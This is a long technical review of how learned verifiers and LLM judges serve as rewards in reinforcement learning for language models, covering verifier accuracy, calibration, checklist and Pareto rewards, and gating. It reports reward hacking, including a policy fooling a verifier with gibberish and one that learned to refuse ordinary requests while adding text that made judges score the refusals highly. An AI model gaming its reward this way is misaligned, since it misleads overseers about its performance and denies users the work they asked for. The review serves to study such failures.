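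| Verifier | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 91% | about 11% | 6% | 0.83 |
| xVerify-8B-I | 90% | about 6% | 15% | 0.79 |

Qwen3-14B scores higher on both accuracy and J. But it accepts nearly twice as many wrong answers, so a developer worried about exploitable errors might reasonably prefer the other verifier. Error rates also vary by subject. xVerify-8B-I rejected 44 per cent of correct answers in maths, compared with 3.5 per cent in chemistry.

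### Evidence that benchmark scores predict training

The strongest evidence comes from *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that also tests whether verifiers notice faulty reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues collected answers to 2,500 science and engineering questions and found that 17 per cent reached the right result through faulty reasoning, as in Tim's problem, where two errors cancelled out to give 34.

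PRIME contains 2,530 answers to college-level questions. To find difficult cases, Wang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge each answer eight times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. Eighteen experts then labelled whether the final result was right and whether the reasoning supported it. CompassVerifier-32B judged the final result correctly 88.7 per cent of the time, but its accuracy was 73.3 per cent when an answer also needed sound reasoning to count as correct. It caught fewer than 5 per cent of the answers that reached the right result through unsound reasoning. Gpt-oss-120b caught 46 per cent, even though the selection had favoured answers on which its verdicts varied.

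They then used PPO to train two policies, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, for 300 steps with each of several verifiers. A response earned the reward only if its final answer matched the reference and the verifier rated its reasoning as sound. The last two columns of the table give each policy's average score on seven benchmarks with known answers.

| Verifier used as reward | Accuracy on PRIME | 8B policy | 14B policy |
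|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |
| Math-Verify | 65.9% | 35.0 | 39.1 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2% | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.7% | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 41.7 | 47.1 |

Across the five learned verifiers, a straight-line fit on verifier accuracy explains 93.7% of the variation in the smaller policy's scores and 92.0% in the larger policy's (R² of 0.937 and 0.920).

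However, five data points are too few to establish a relationship that precisely. By a standard calculation, the 95 per cent interval around the first figure runs from about 0.35 to nearly 1. Including Math-Verify lowers the two figures to about 0.59 and 0.85. Leaving it out is defensible because it is a set of rules and can't check reasoning, but the drop shows how much the result depends on a single verifier.

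Higher accuracy may also not explain why some verifiers trained better policies. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with gpt-oss-120b checking only the final result. The smaller policy's score fell from 41.7 to 37.1 and the larger one's from 47.1 to 43.2. Each drop erased about three-fifths of gpt-oss-120b's lead over CompassVerifier-32B, which rarely rejects a response because of its reasoning. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect whether the reward covered reasoning rather than the verifier's overall error rate.

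Yan and colleagues report a similar pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths with GRPO, using verifiers that ranged from 61 to 95 per cent accuracy on their benchmark. The policies improved most with the two most accurate verifiers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, while weak verifiers could leave the policy worse than before training. They found a similar difference when they used verifiers to filter solutions for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper gives these results only as curves, and the range of verifier accuracy is so wide that the results mainly show that a very poor verifier is a bad choice.

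### Evidence that they do not rank the better verifiers

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues asked whether the same holds for tasks without a single right answer. They used medical questions from HealthBench and legal and financial ones from PRBench. Each question comes with a rubric that lists criteria, such as "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious", and the points for each. The verifier decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

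They screened 52 language models as verifiers and trained policies with 12 of them, using more than 11,000 hours on H100 processors. Three stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges, both labeling the data used to measure each verifier's accuracy and scoring the trained policies. The table gives some results for Qwen3 8B on the hard HealthBench questions.

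| Verifier used as reward | Agreement with reference judges | F1 | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.54 | 0.21 |

LFM2 24B, which agreed with the judges only slightly more often than chance, was a poor reward. The smallest policy collapsed when trained with it, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. Agreement with the judges is much less useful for ranking the other verifiers. Qwen3 Next 80B was 16 points less accurate than GPT oss 20B but trained a slightly better policy. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had the same F1, but training with Qwen3 8B halved the policy's score, while training with Gemma 4 26B more than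 doubled it. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why Qwen3 8B failed. During screening it had returned no verdict on 8 per cent of the criteria, which neither accuracy nor F1 counts, but nobody has shown that these missing verdicts caused the failure.

They also compared simple rules for choosing a verifier across all three fields. Always choosing Gemma 4 26B produced policies that scored an average of 0.010 below the best available, on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. Choosing the cheapest verifier with at least 80 per cent accuracy produced an average shortfall of 0.027. This second rule failed badly in one setting, the mixed set of medical questions, where the shortfall was 0.062 and the policy made less than half of the possible improvement. Both rules save a lot of money. At the recorded prices, grading a thousand answers cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4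 26B.

Choosing the verifier by agreement was only slightly better than choosing by price. A rule that maximised a combination of F1 and rank correlation lost 0.024 on average, while always taking the cheapest verifier lost 0.028. This comparison slightly favours choosing by price, because the cheapest candidate was usually GPT oss 20B, which is fairly accurate. Plesner and colleagues picked their preferred rules after seeing the results, so the rules would probably do somewhat worse on a new set of verifiers.

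### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which verifiers each study included. Across all 12 verifiers on the hard medical questions, accuracy explains only about 12 per cent of the variation in the larger policy's score. Removing Qwen3 8B, which fails for unknown reasons, raises this to about 74 per cent. Also removing LFM2 24B, which is plainly bad, lowers it to about 45 per cent. A single verifier can therefore change the correlation substantially. PRIME's five verifiers included neither kind. Its high R² is more impressive than it would be with a wider range of accuracy, but a sample of five was also unlikely to include a case like Qwen3 8B.

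Plesner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a statistical analysis of all their results. When they excluded Qwen3 8B as a verifier, accuracy accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation associated with the choice of verifier. When they included it and looked only at the largest policy, the best single measure accounted for about 10 per cent.

Small differences in accuracy are also hard to measure. The mixed set of medical questions used for screening had 454 criteria, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a verifier with 80 per cent accuracy, and the real uncertainty is larger because criteria for the same answer are related. The reference judges agreed with each other on only 84 to 91 per cent of these criteria, so a verifier that agrees with them 86 per cent of the time is about as close to them as they are to one another. None of these studies repeated its training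 runs with enough random seeds to separate the verifier's effect from chance.

The results also depend on how the trained policies are scored. Wang and colleagues used questions with known answers, so a policy couldn't raise its score by appealing to a judge's biases. In the rubric study, language models both supplied the reward and judged the outcome. If these models all overrate the same feature, a policy trained with any of the verifiers can learn to produce it and score well with all the judges, which would make the verifiers look more alike than they are. Length may be such a feature. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000, whichever verifier supplied the reward. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell whether the added text is useful detail or padding.

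The runs were also short, at 100 steps for the medical questions and 50 for the others. Policies in other experiments have taken several hundred steps to exploit a verifier. The finding that verifiers using little compute are nearly as good as those using more therefore applies to early training, when ordinary errors matter most, and may not hold later. The runs also had no KL penalty to slow the policies' drift from the starting model.

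Together, the results support using a benchmark to discard clearly bad verifiers. They give much weaker support for using it to choose between two verifiers whose scores differ by a few points, especially when the policy's task differs from the benchmark's.

### What accuracy leaves out

A verifier can make many errors on a benchmark that would not affect training. Suppose all eight answers to a question meet a criterion, but the verifier marks it as unmet in every one. The benchmark counts eight errors, but GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels a deduction shared by all eight answers. An error on only one of the answers would do more harm, because it changes that answer's reward relative to the others.

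Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly the same score, even if it ranks them perfectly. This is because the policy's expected reward barely changes, whichever answers it gives more often. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can train the policy faster. This could help explain why training went so poorly with the least accurate reward model that Lv and colleagues tried, whose scores clustered around 0.5.

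GRPO partly removes this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. Scores of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. But the division also magnifies meaningless differences. If all eight answers are correct and the verifier scores them between 0.95 and 0.97, perhaps because of their wording, training will push just as hard towards the higher-scoring wording as it would towards a correct answer in a group that also contained wrong ones.

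*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test made of questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. In the rest of the benchmark, the model must pick the one good response out of four.

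A verifier's ability to pick the best answer can also be a poor guide to how it scores the others. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two early verifiers for agents that fix software bugs. Using the first to choose among several attempts raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points, and using the second raised it by 4.5. As rewards, the first trained the policy smoothly, but the second led to collapse.

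The two differed on a measure called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap was 0.095, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose that three of six answers are correct and two verifiers score them as follows:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUC |
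|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Verifier B | 0.95, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.33 |

Both verifiers give a correct answer the highest score, so they are equally good for best-of-n selection, which keeps only the top-scoring answer. GRPO trains on all six answers, and with verifier B as the reward, two of the correct answers get advantages of −0.98 and −1.34, while one of the wrong ones gets +1.16.

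The verifier that trained well was also about three times better calibrated. Shum and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's score and the share of its answers that are correct. If answers scored around 0.9 are right only 60 per cent of the time, the gap for that group is 0.3. Selection performance is a poor guide to calibration. Two verifiers trained on different proportions of good and bad examples chose a working solution for 71.0 and 70.6 per cent of tasks, but their calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.54.

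It is less clear that poor calibration caused the collapse. Halving all of a verifier's scores, for example, would ruin its calibration without changing the advantages in GRPO. Calibration matters more when the score is compared with something on a fixed scale, such as a threshold or the result of a unit test. In a later comparison of two reward models with similar selection performance, the policy trained with the poorly calibrated one again did much worse, solving 12.0 per cent of tasks on one software benchmark, against 20.4 per cent with the better model. But the poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUC, so the experiment can't show whether calibration or AUC caused the difference.

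The best reward model may also depend on which policy it trains. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with best-of-n results. In reinforcement learning, a high score was helpful but didn't ensure a good policy, because performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model lineages. One possible reason is that a reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, as Razin and colleagues show.

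A verifier can still be a good reward without sharing the policy's lineage. In the rubric study, the Gemma models were among the best rewards for Qwen policies, and Qwen3 8B was the worst reward for a policy that started as the same model. Gpt-oss-120b also trained the best Qwen policies in the PRIME experiments. Those verifiers were mostly prompted general language models, while Malik and colleagues studied reward models trained on comparisons, so the lineage effect may be specific to that kind of reward model.

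### Accuracy when the policy changes

A benchmark tests a verifier on answers from particular models, but the model being trained soon produces different answers. For example, all the answers in the cross-domain VerifyBench came from QwQ-32B, so its scores measure how well verifiers judge that one model's answers.

A verifier with the same low error rates in training as on a benchmark can still reward more wrong answers than correct ones when the policy is rarely right. A benchmark with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers does not reveal this problem.

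The error rates can also get worse. Shum and colleagues tested five versions of their verifier, which differed only in the proportion of good and bad training examples, on attempts from two coding models. All five separated good from bad attempts less well when the attempts came from the stronger model:

| Good to bad examples in training | AUC, weaker model | AUC, stronger model | Calibration error, weaker model | Calibration error, stronger model |
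|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 |

The stronger model solved 67 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and the weaker one 52 per cent. Verifiers trained mostly on failures probably predicted failure too often, and this error grew as the success rate rose. The success rate of a policy that improves during training would also rise. However, the two models are not stages of one training run, so the decline during training could be much larger or smaller.

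Training the verifier on a wider range of answers may slow the decline. In another test, Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on attempts from the coding model in question, from a different model, or from both. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both coding models, although it was not always best for selection or calibration.

More training data also helped the verifier score unusual attempts more accurately. A verifier trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse at selection as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool was more likely to include an unfamiliar attempt that the verifier scored too highly. With more than 20,000 examples, selection generally kept improving as the pool grew.

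None of this prepares a verifier for answers that a policy has learned to produce because they fool it. Yan and colleagues list reward hacking among the things their benchmark cannot detect, and Plesner and colleagues ran no dedicated test for it. Li and colleagues later evaluated the fine-tuned verifier that had failed in the hybrid of Huang and colleagues. It scored 81.9 per cent, while general-verifier, which caused no trouble in the same hybrid, scored 79.0. On the maths questions the gap was wider, at 76.2 to 68.8. A developer choosing between the two by benchmark accuracy would have picked the one that the policy learned to fool with "{" and gibberish. The benchmark consists of genuine attempts by QwQ-32B, so it does not measure how a verifier treats such answers.

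## Learned verifiers that served as the reward, and what made the difference

In January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, published reports on reasoning models they had trained with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1 because of the risk of reward hacking and the effort of retraining them. But Moonshot AI used a learned verifier as the reward for mathematics when it trained Kimi k1.5.

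Moonshot used a learned verifier as the reward because rules can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. It built two reward models, each of which received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. The first was a plain scalar model, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples to return one number directly. The second was trained on about as many examples with written reasoning, and it worked through the comparison before giving a verdict. In manual spot checks, the scalar model was right about 84.4 per cent of the time and the reasoning model 98.5 per cent. Moonshot chose the reasoning model as the reward.

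Reasoning before giving a verdict therefore cut the error rate about tenfold. But the spot checks covered finished answers, so they don't show how accurate either model would stay if a policy trained on its verdicts. Moonshot's decision is also closer to DeepSeek's than it looks, because the verifier had a reference answer and only had to decide whether two results match, which DeepSeek did with rules. Tasks without a reference answer are a harder test of learned rewards.

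### A proof verifier that improves along with the policy

Later in 2025, DeepSeek took on mathematical proofs, which often have no final result to check against a known answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* describes how the company trained a proof verifier and then used it as the reward.

The developers collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and generated candidate proofs with one of their own models. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and then gives one of the three scores. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

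A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing faults that aren't there. To close this loophole, experts rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, and the developers trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The developers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The rise is weak evidence by itself that the analyses improved, because the verifier was trained to increase that rating.

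The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-assessment. That mark is high when the model's own score agrees with the verifier's and the meta-verifier finds the analysis sound. If the analysis is of top quality, the rewards are as follows:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
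|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A policy earns 0.24 if it reports that its proof failed, and nothing if it rates the failed proof perfect. This encourages the policy to look for faults and repair them before it finishes. It doesn't protect against the verifier's false acceptances, because a flawed proof that the verifier accepts earns the full reward if the policy also rates it perfect.

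As the policy improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier misses more of them, so the developers keep adding labelled proofs to the verifier's training data. For each new proof, they sample many independent analyses. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault multiple times, and the majority verdict decides whether the fault is real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

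Repeating the analysis helps if the verifier sometimes detects a fault. If each analysis has a 20 per cent chance of finding it, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if the verifier never detects a kind of fault, every analysis will miss it, the procedure will label the proof correct, and the next verifier will learn to accept similar proofs. The developers report that their automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, which suggests that such errors were not widespread.

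The best evidence that the policy learned mathematics, and not only how to satisfy the verifier, comes from human graders. For each contest problem, the system kept a pool of proofs, sampled 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

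The expert grades for the three contests cover only 24 problems, though, and the proofs came from a long search, so the grades are weaker evidence about the typical rollout in training. The paper's comparison of single attempts with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on DeepSeek's own verifier, whose scores may be biased towards the policy trained on them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* also does not compare the full system with versions that lack the meta-verifier or the new labels, so it can't show which part made the difference. DeepSeek also retrained the verifier in every round, extra work that it had avoided with DeepSeek-R1.

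### A learned score added to a correct reward

Kwok and colleagues used a learned score alongside a reliable reward instead of replacing it. The score was their probability-weighted average of all the marks that a language model might give. Its main benefit for training is that it avoids ties, from which GRPO learns nothing. Judges that report only their most likely mark often produce them. In one example, two agents tried to speed up a database query, and only one of them had properly checked that its version gave the same output. Kwok and colleagues compared the two attempts 100 times:

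| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely mark, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average over marks, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average over marks, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The finer scores replaced most of the ties with correct comparisons, but they sometimes ranked the wrong attempt higher, which the coarse judge never did.

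The first training experiment used soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that learns from stored attempts, to fine-tune a robot policy on a simulated task. The simulator rewarded success, and a verifier added a progress score between 0 and 1 at each step, computed from ten frames of the attempt. Without the progress score, the policy needed about 1.8 times as many training steps to reach success rates between 20 and 60 per cent. The final success rate, averaged over five random seeds, was 76 per cent with the score and 69 per cent without it.

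The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B on MATH problems using GRPO with groups of 16. The reward was the sum of a score for the correct answer, a score for format and 0.1 times the verifier's score for the reasoning. The gain was smaller in this experiment. Across three seeds, training reached the same accuracy in about 10 per cent fewer steps.

Both designs limited how much a false acceptance could increase the reward. By default, the robot received progress scores only for attempts that succeeded, so they could not raise the reward for a failed attempt. In the maths experiment, the scores were standardised within each group, so two scores in a group of 16 can differ by at most about 5.7. Multiplied by the weight of 0.1, this becomes 0.57, which is less than the full mark for a correct answer. A wrong answer therefore can't receive a higher reward than a correct one in the same format, however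 much the verifier overrates it.

The small weight gives less protection when all 16 answers are wrong. If they also share the same format, only the verifier's score separates them. The usual GRPO formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes those differences equally large whatever the weight. Kwok and colleagues intend the score to help in these groups, where the ordinary reward provides no training signal, but the groups also have no correct answers to earn a higher reward than an answer that exploits the verifier.

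The simulator and the answer key measured the results, so the gains reflect real success. These results support using learned scores to supplement a correct reward, but they don't show whether such a score could work alone. Kwok and colleagues also limit their claim to single-turn settings. They have not tested long tasks in which an agent takes many dependent actions and the verifier rewards each one.

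### Judges that reason before scoring

Moonshot compared a plain and a reasoning reward model only on accuracy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with each kind of judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The tasks were general requests to a chatbot, and the judges rated overall quality from 0 to 9, a broader measure than correctness.

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses, and smaller Qwen3 models were then trained to reproduce those scores. One group learned to return the score directly. The other first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores (distillation), and was then trained with reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the only reward for policies that started from three small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and trained for up to 1,200 steps. The reference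 judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests.

Every policy trained with a direct judge ended up severely hacking its reward. The training judge's score rose, in most cases to the maximum of 9, while the reference judge's score fell. With larger judges, the reference judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

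The table compares several judges. Agreement is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Judge used as reward | Agreement with reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policy late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, direct score with a rubric | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning with distillation | 85.9 | Very high |
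| 8B, reasoning with distillation | 89.3 | Very high |

Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses would have been a poor basis for choosing a reward here. The direct judge with a rubric had the highest agreement, but training against it still led to reward hacking. The policy trained against the small reasoning judge got a very high score, even though that judge had the lowest agreement in the table.

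The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned that high score by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to treat the refusals as correct, not by giving better responses. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they read. The reference judge also accepted these outputs, even after several changes to its instructions, including rules written against this pattern.

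The outputs also did well under a second judge, GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that used this judge, the policy beat the baseline model about 90 per cent of the time. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter model that refused to do its tasks, but it ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3.

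The study's outputs are a warning about how researchers measure success, because a reference judge can stand in for the true reward only until the policy learns to fool it. Based on the reference judge's scores alone, the study would be strong evidence for reasoning judges. One hint of the problem was that the reference judge's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Ordinary reward hacking opens a gap between the training judge's scores and the reference judge's, but no such gap appeared here.

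Distillation may explain why. A judge that learns to imitate the reference judge's reasoning probably also learns to make the same mistakes, so an output that fools one is likely to fool the other. Consistent with this, policies trained against reasoning judges that had skipped distillation found exploits that the reference judge rejected. If this explanation is right, a reference judge should share as little as possible with the verifier it checks. Choosing a different model may not be enough, since the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, although OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

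Liu and colleagues also varied how much the 8B judge reasoned. Versions that wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens had agreements of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 with the reference judge, and the policies' scores from that judge improved on average with longer reasoning. But the reference judge had also accepted the refusals, so these higher scores don't establish that longer reasoning leads to better policies.

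### Several checks instead of one verdict

Another approach is to divide a broad judgement into narrow ones. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Soft-RLVR. A language model turns each instruction into a checklist of usually five to eight yes/no questions. A verifier answers each question about the policy's response, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. If the instruction asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that meets two of these three requirements earns 0.67.

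Command R7B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, was trained on about 56,000 instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length limits and required words. The learned reward did not use such a program, but the checkable requirements made a reliable final test possible, because the benchmark IFEval checks the same kinds of requirement by rules.

| Reward | IFEval score after 500 steps |
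|---|---|
| No training | 73.9 |
| Single verdict, 20B verifier | 80.8 |
| Checklist, 20B verifier | 84.2 |
| Checklist, 120B verifier | 85.0 |
| Single verdict, 120B verifier | 85.6 |
| Rules | 88.9 |

With the larger verifier, the checklist reward produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the rules did. This is some of the clearest evidence that a learned score can work as the only reward, because outputs that only fooled the verifier would not have raised the IFEval score. But IFEval mostly tests form, so it can't show whether the content of the responses got better or worse.

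The checklist helped only with the weaker verifier. With the stronger one, a single verdict did 0.6 points better, but that difference could easily be chance, and Dash and colleagues report the best of several learning rates for each setting. The single verdicts were also noisy when measured against the rules, with a J of only 0.14 for the smaller verifier and 0.26 for the larger one, yet both trained better policies. This fits the theory that any positive J allows learning when errors are not exploitable. The true quality of the verdicts may also have been higher, since a verifier that judges the whole response can reject it for bad content that the rules ignore.

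A checklist helps a noisy verifier because averaging the verdicts cancels some of its errors. A single yes/no verdict has a variance of at most 0.25. The average of six verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most 0.25/6, or about 0.04. Errors about the same response tend to be correlated, so the real reduction is smaller.

The price is that partial credit rewards incomplete answers. Dash and colleagues work out when the benefit is sure to exceed this cost. For a response that fails at least one requirement, the checklist gives an update at least as close to the ideal one if

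(a′ + J′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ a

where a is the false acceptance rate of the single verdict, a′ and J′ are the false acceptance rate and J of the checklist verdicts, Δ is the share of requirements that the response meets, and K is the number of checks. For the smaller verifier, a is 0.34, a′ is 0.28 and J′ is 0.59. With six checks, the condition holds for a failed response that meets two requirements, but not for one that meets three or more. Responses that are nearly right thus fall outside the guarantee, and the case for checklists there rests on the training results.

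Shorter runs of 200 steps compared the effects of errors in the checklists and errors in the verdicts. With the larger verifier, the policy scored 84.0 when DeepSeek-R1 had written the checklists and 86.6 when the checklists came from the dataset's own list of requirements. Training with rules gave 87.2. Errors in the checklists therefore lowered the score by about 2.6 points and errors in the verdicts by about 0.6. With the smaller verifier, the drops were 3.5 and 1.3 points.

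When the untrained policy acted as the verifier, using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, training produced no improvement. When the policy and the verifier shared parameters, so that each update changed both, the IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. An update could then raise the reward by making the verifier output "yes" more often, without improving the responses. Adding labelled examples, recent responses and a penalty for doubtful "yes" verdicts prevented the collapse, but the score reached only 77.0 after 100 steps.

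DeepSeek's proof writer also starts as a copy of its verifier, but DeepSeek trains the two in turns, so updating the writer can't make the verifier more lenient during the same phase.

### Ranking answers without averaging the checks

An average hides which requirements a response failed. Suppose three responses to the Paris instruction receive these verdicts:

| Response | Three bullet points | About Paris | Avoids "travel" | Average |
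|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |

A and B tie, although A uses the forbidden word and B has the wrong number of bullet points. In a group of these three, GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +0.71 each and C −1.41. The average also places B above C, which is right only if the two requirements B meets matter more than the one it fails.

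Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid that assumption. In a Pareto ranking, one response beats another only if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. Here A beats C, and B has no fixed place. Three complete rankings agree with this: A–B–C, A–C–B and B–A–C. Training increases their combined probability, which in this case simplifies to

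exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_C))

where s is a score that rises as the policy becomes more likely than a reference model to write the response. B drops out of the formula, so this group teaches the policy nothing about B.

A policy trained on the average of many checks can pass nearly all of them and still fail a rare case, as a small programming task shows. The policy had to assemble a program that labels the numbers from 1 to 60 according to whether they are divisible by 3, by 11 or by both, and each number served as one check. After about 154,000 sampled programs, the policy trained on the average passed 98 per cent of the checks but had only a 0.03 per cent chance of correctly labelling 33, the one number divisible by both. The policy trained on Pareto rankings labelled 33 correctly more than 99 per cent of the time.

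The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. On MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B passed all the tests for 44.7 per cent of problems with Pareto rankings and 42.5 per cent with averages. On a set of instructions with one to five requirements each, a 4-billion-parameter model met every requirement for 61.3 per cent of instructions with Pareto rankings and 57.1 per cent with averages.

Yamashita and colleagues used code tests and exact constraints, so their method remains unproven with learned verifiers, whose errors would leave many pairs of responses unranked. Suppose one response meets eight requirements and another meets seven of the same eight, and the verifier makes independent errors at the rates that Dash and colleagues measured for their smaller verifier. The method would rank the better response higher about 37 per cent of the time and lower about 11 per cent of the time, and would otherwise leave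 the pair unranked.

Pareto ranking could still limit some exploits. If a policy learned to trigger a false acceptance on one check, that acceptance could not make up for failing another. But the response would still rank above one that failed the exploited check and got the same verdicts on all the others.

### What the successes have in common

The clearest successes used an outside measure that the policy could not influence: expert graders for the proofs, a simulator and an answer key for the supplementary scores, and rules for the checklists. Such a measure lets a reader tell success from reward hacking, though it does not make training work. The study of reasoning judges would also have counted as a success if no one had examined the outputs.

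The successful verifiers also had an advantage over the policy. Moonshot's had the reference answer, the checklist verifiers were larger than the model they trained, and DeepSeek's had expert labels and many repeated analyses. Only the checklist study tested this condition separately. It kept the checklists fixed and changed the verifier, and the gain disappeared when the verifier was no stronger than the policy.

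Many of the successful verifiers wrote out their reasoning, but that does not explain their success. The reasoning judges without distillation failed, as did the fine-tuned reasoning verifier in Huang and colleagues' hybrid, while xVerify, which writes no reasoning, showed no sign of hacking in the same hybrid. The successful designs also tended to limit how much reward one wrong verdict could give, by using a reward for correct answers, a list of narrow questions or repeated checks. Kwok and colleagues did not test their score without the reward for correct answers, so we can't tell from their results how much of the stability came from that reward.

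Retraining the verifier is the least tested of these conditions. DeepSeek combined it with expert labels, meta-verification and self-assessment, and none of the studies here trained the same policy with and without it. Training length may also explain the difference in outcomes. The checklist runs ended after 500 steps and the cheap-verifier study's after at most 100, whereas the policies in the study of reasoning judges trained for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores rose sharply. Batch sizes and tasks differed, so the step counts are not directly comparable, but a longer checklist run might have ended differently.

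## Using the score as a conservative gate during training

Several of the successful designs limited the reward that one wrong verdict could produce. A conservative gate is stricter. Another check has to approve the answer first, so the learned verifier can withhold a reward but can't grant one on its own. The PRIME experiments used such a gate, with a match to the reference answer as the other check.

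### Requiring both checks or either one

Let R be 1 if a rule-based check accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. Let V be the learned verifier's verdict in the same form, for example whether its score exceeds 0.9. The reward can combine them in two simple ways:

both accept: R × V

either accepts: 1 − (1 − R)(1 − V)

The first rule rewards only answers that R has already accepted, so V can't add a false acceptance, however inaccurate V is. Under the second rule, a false acceptance by either check earns the full reward.

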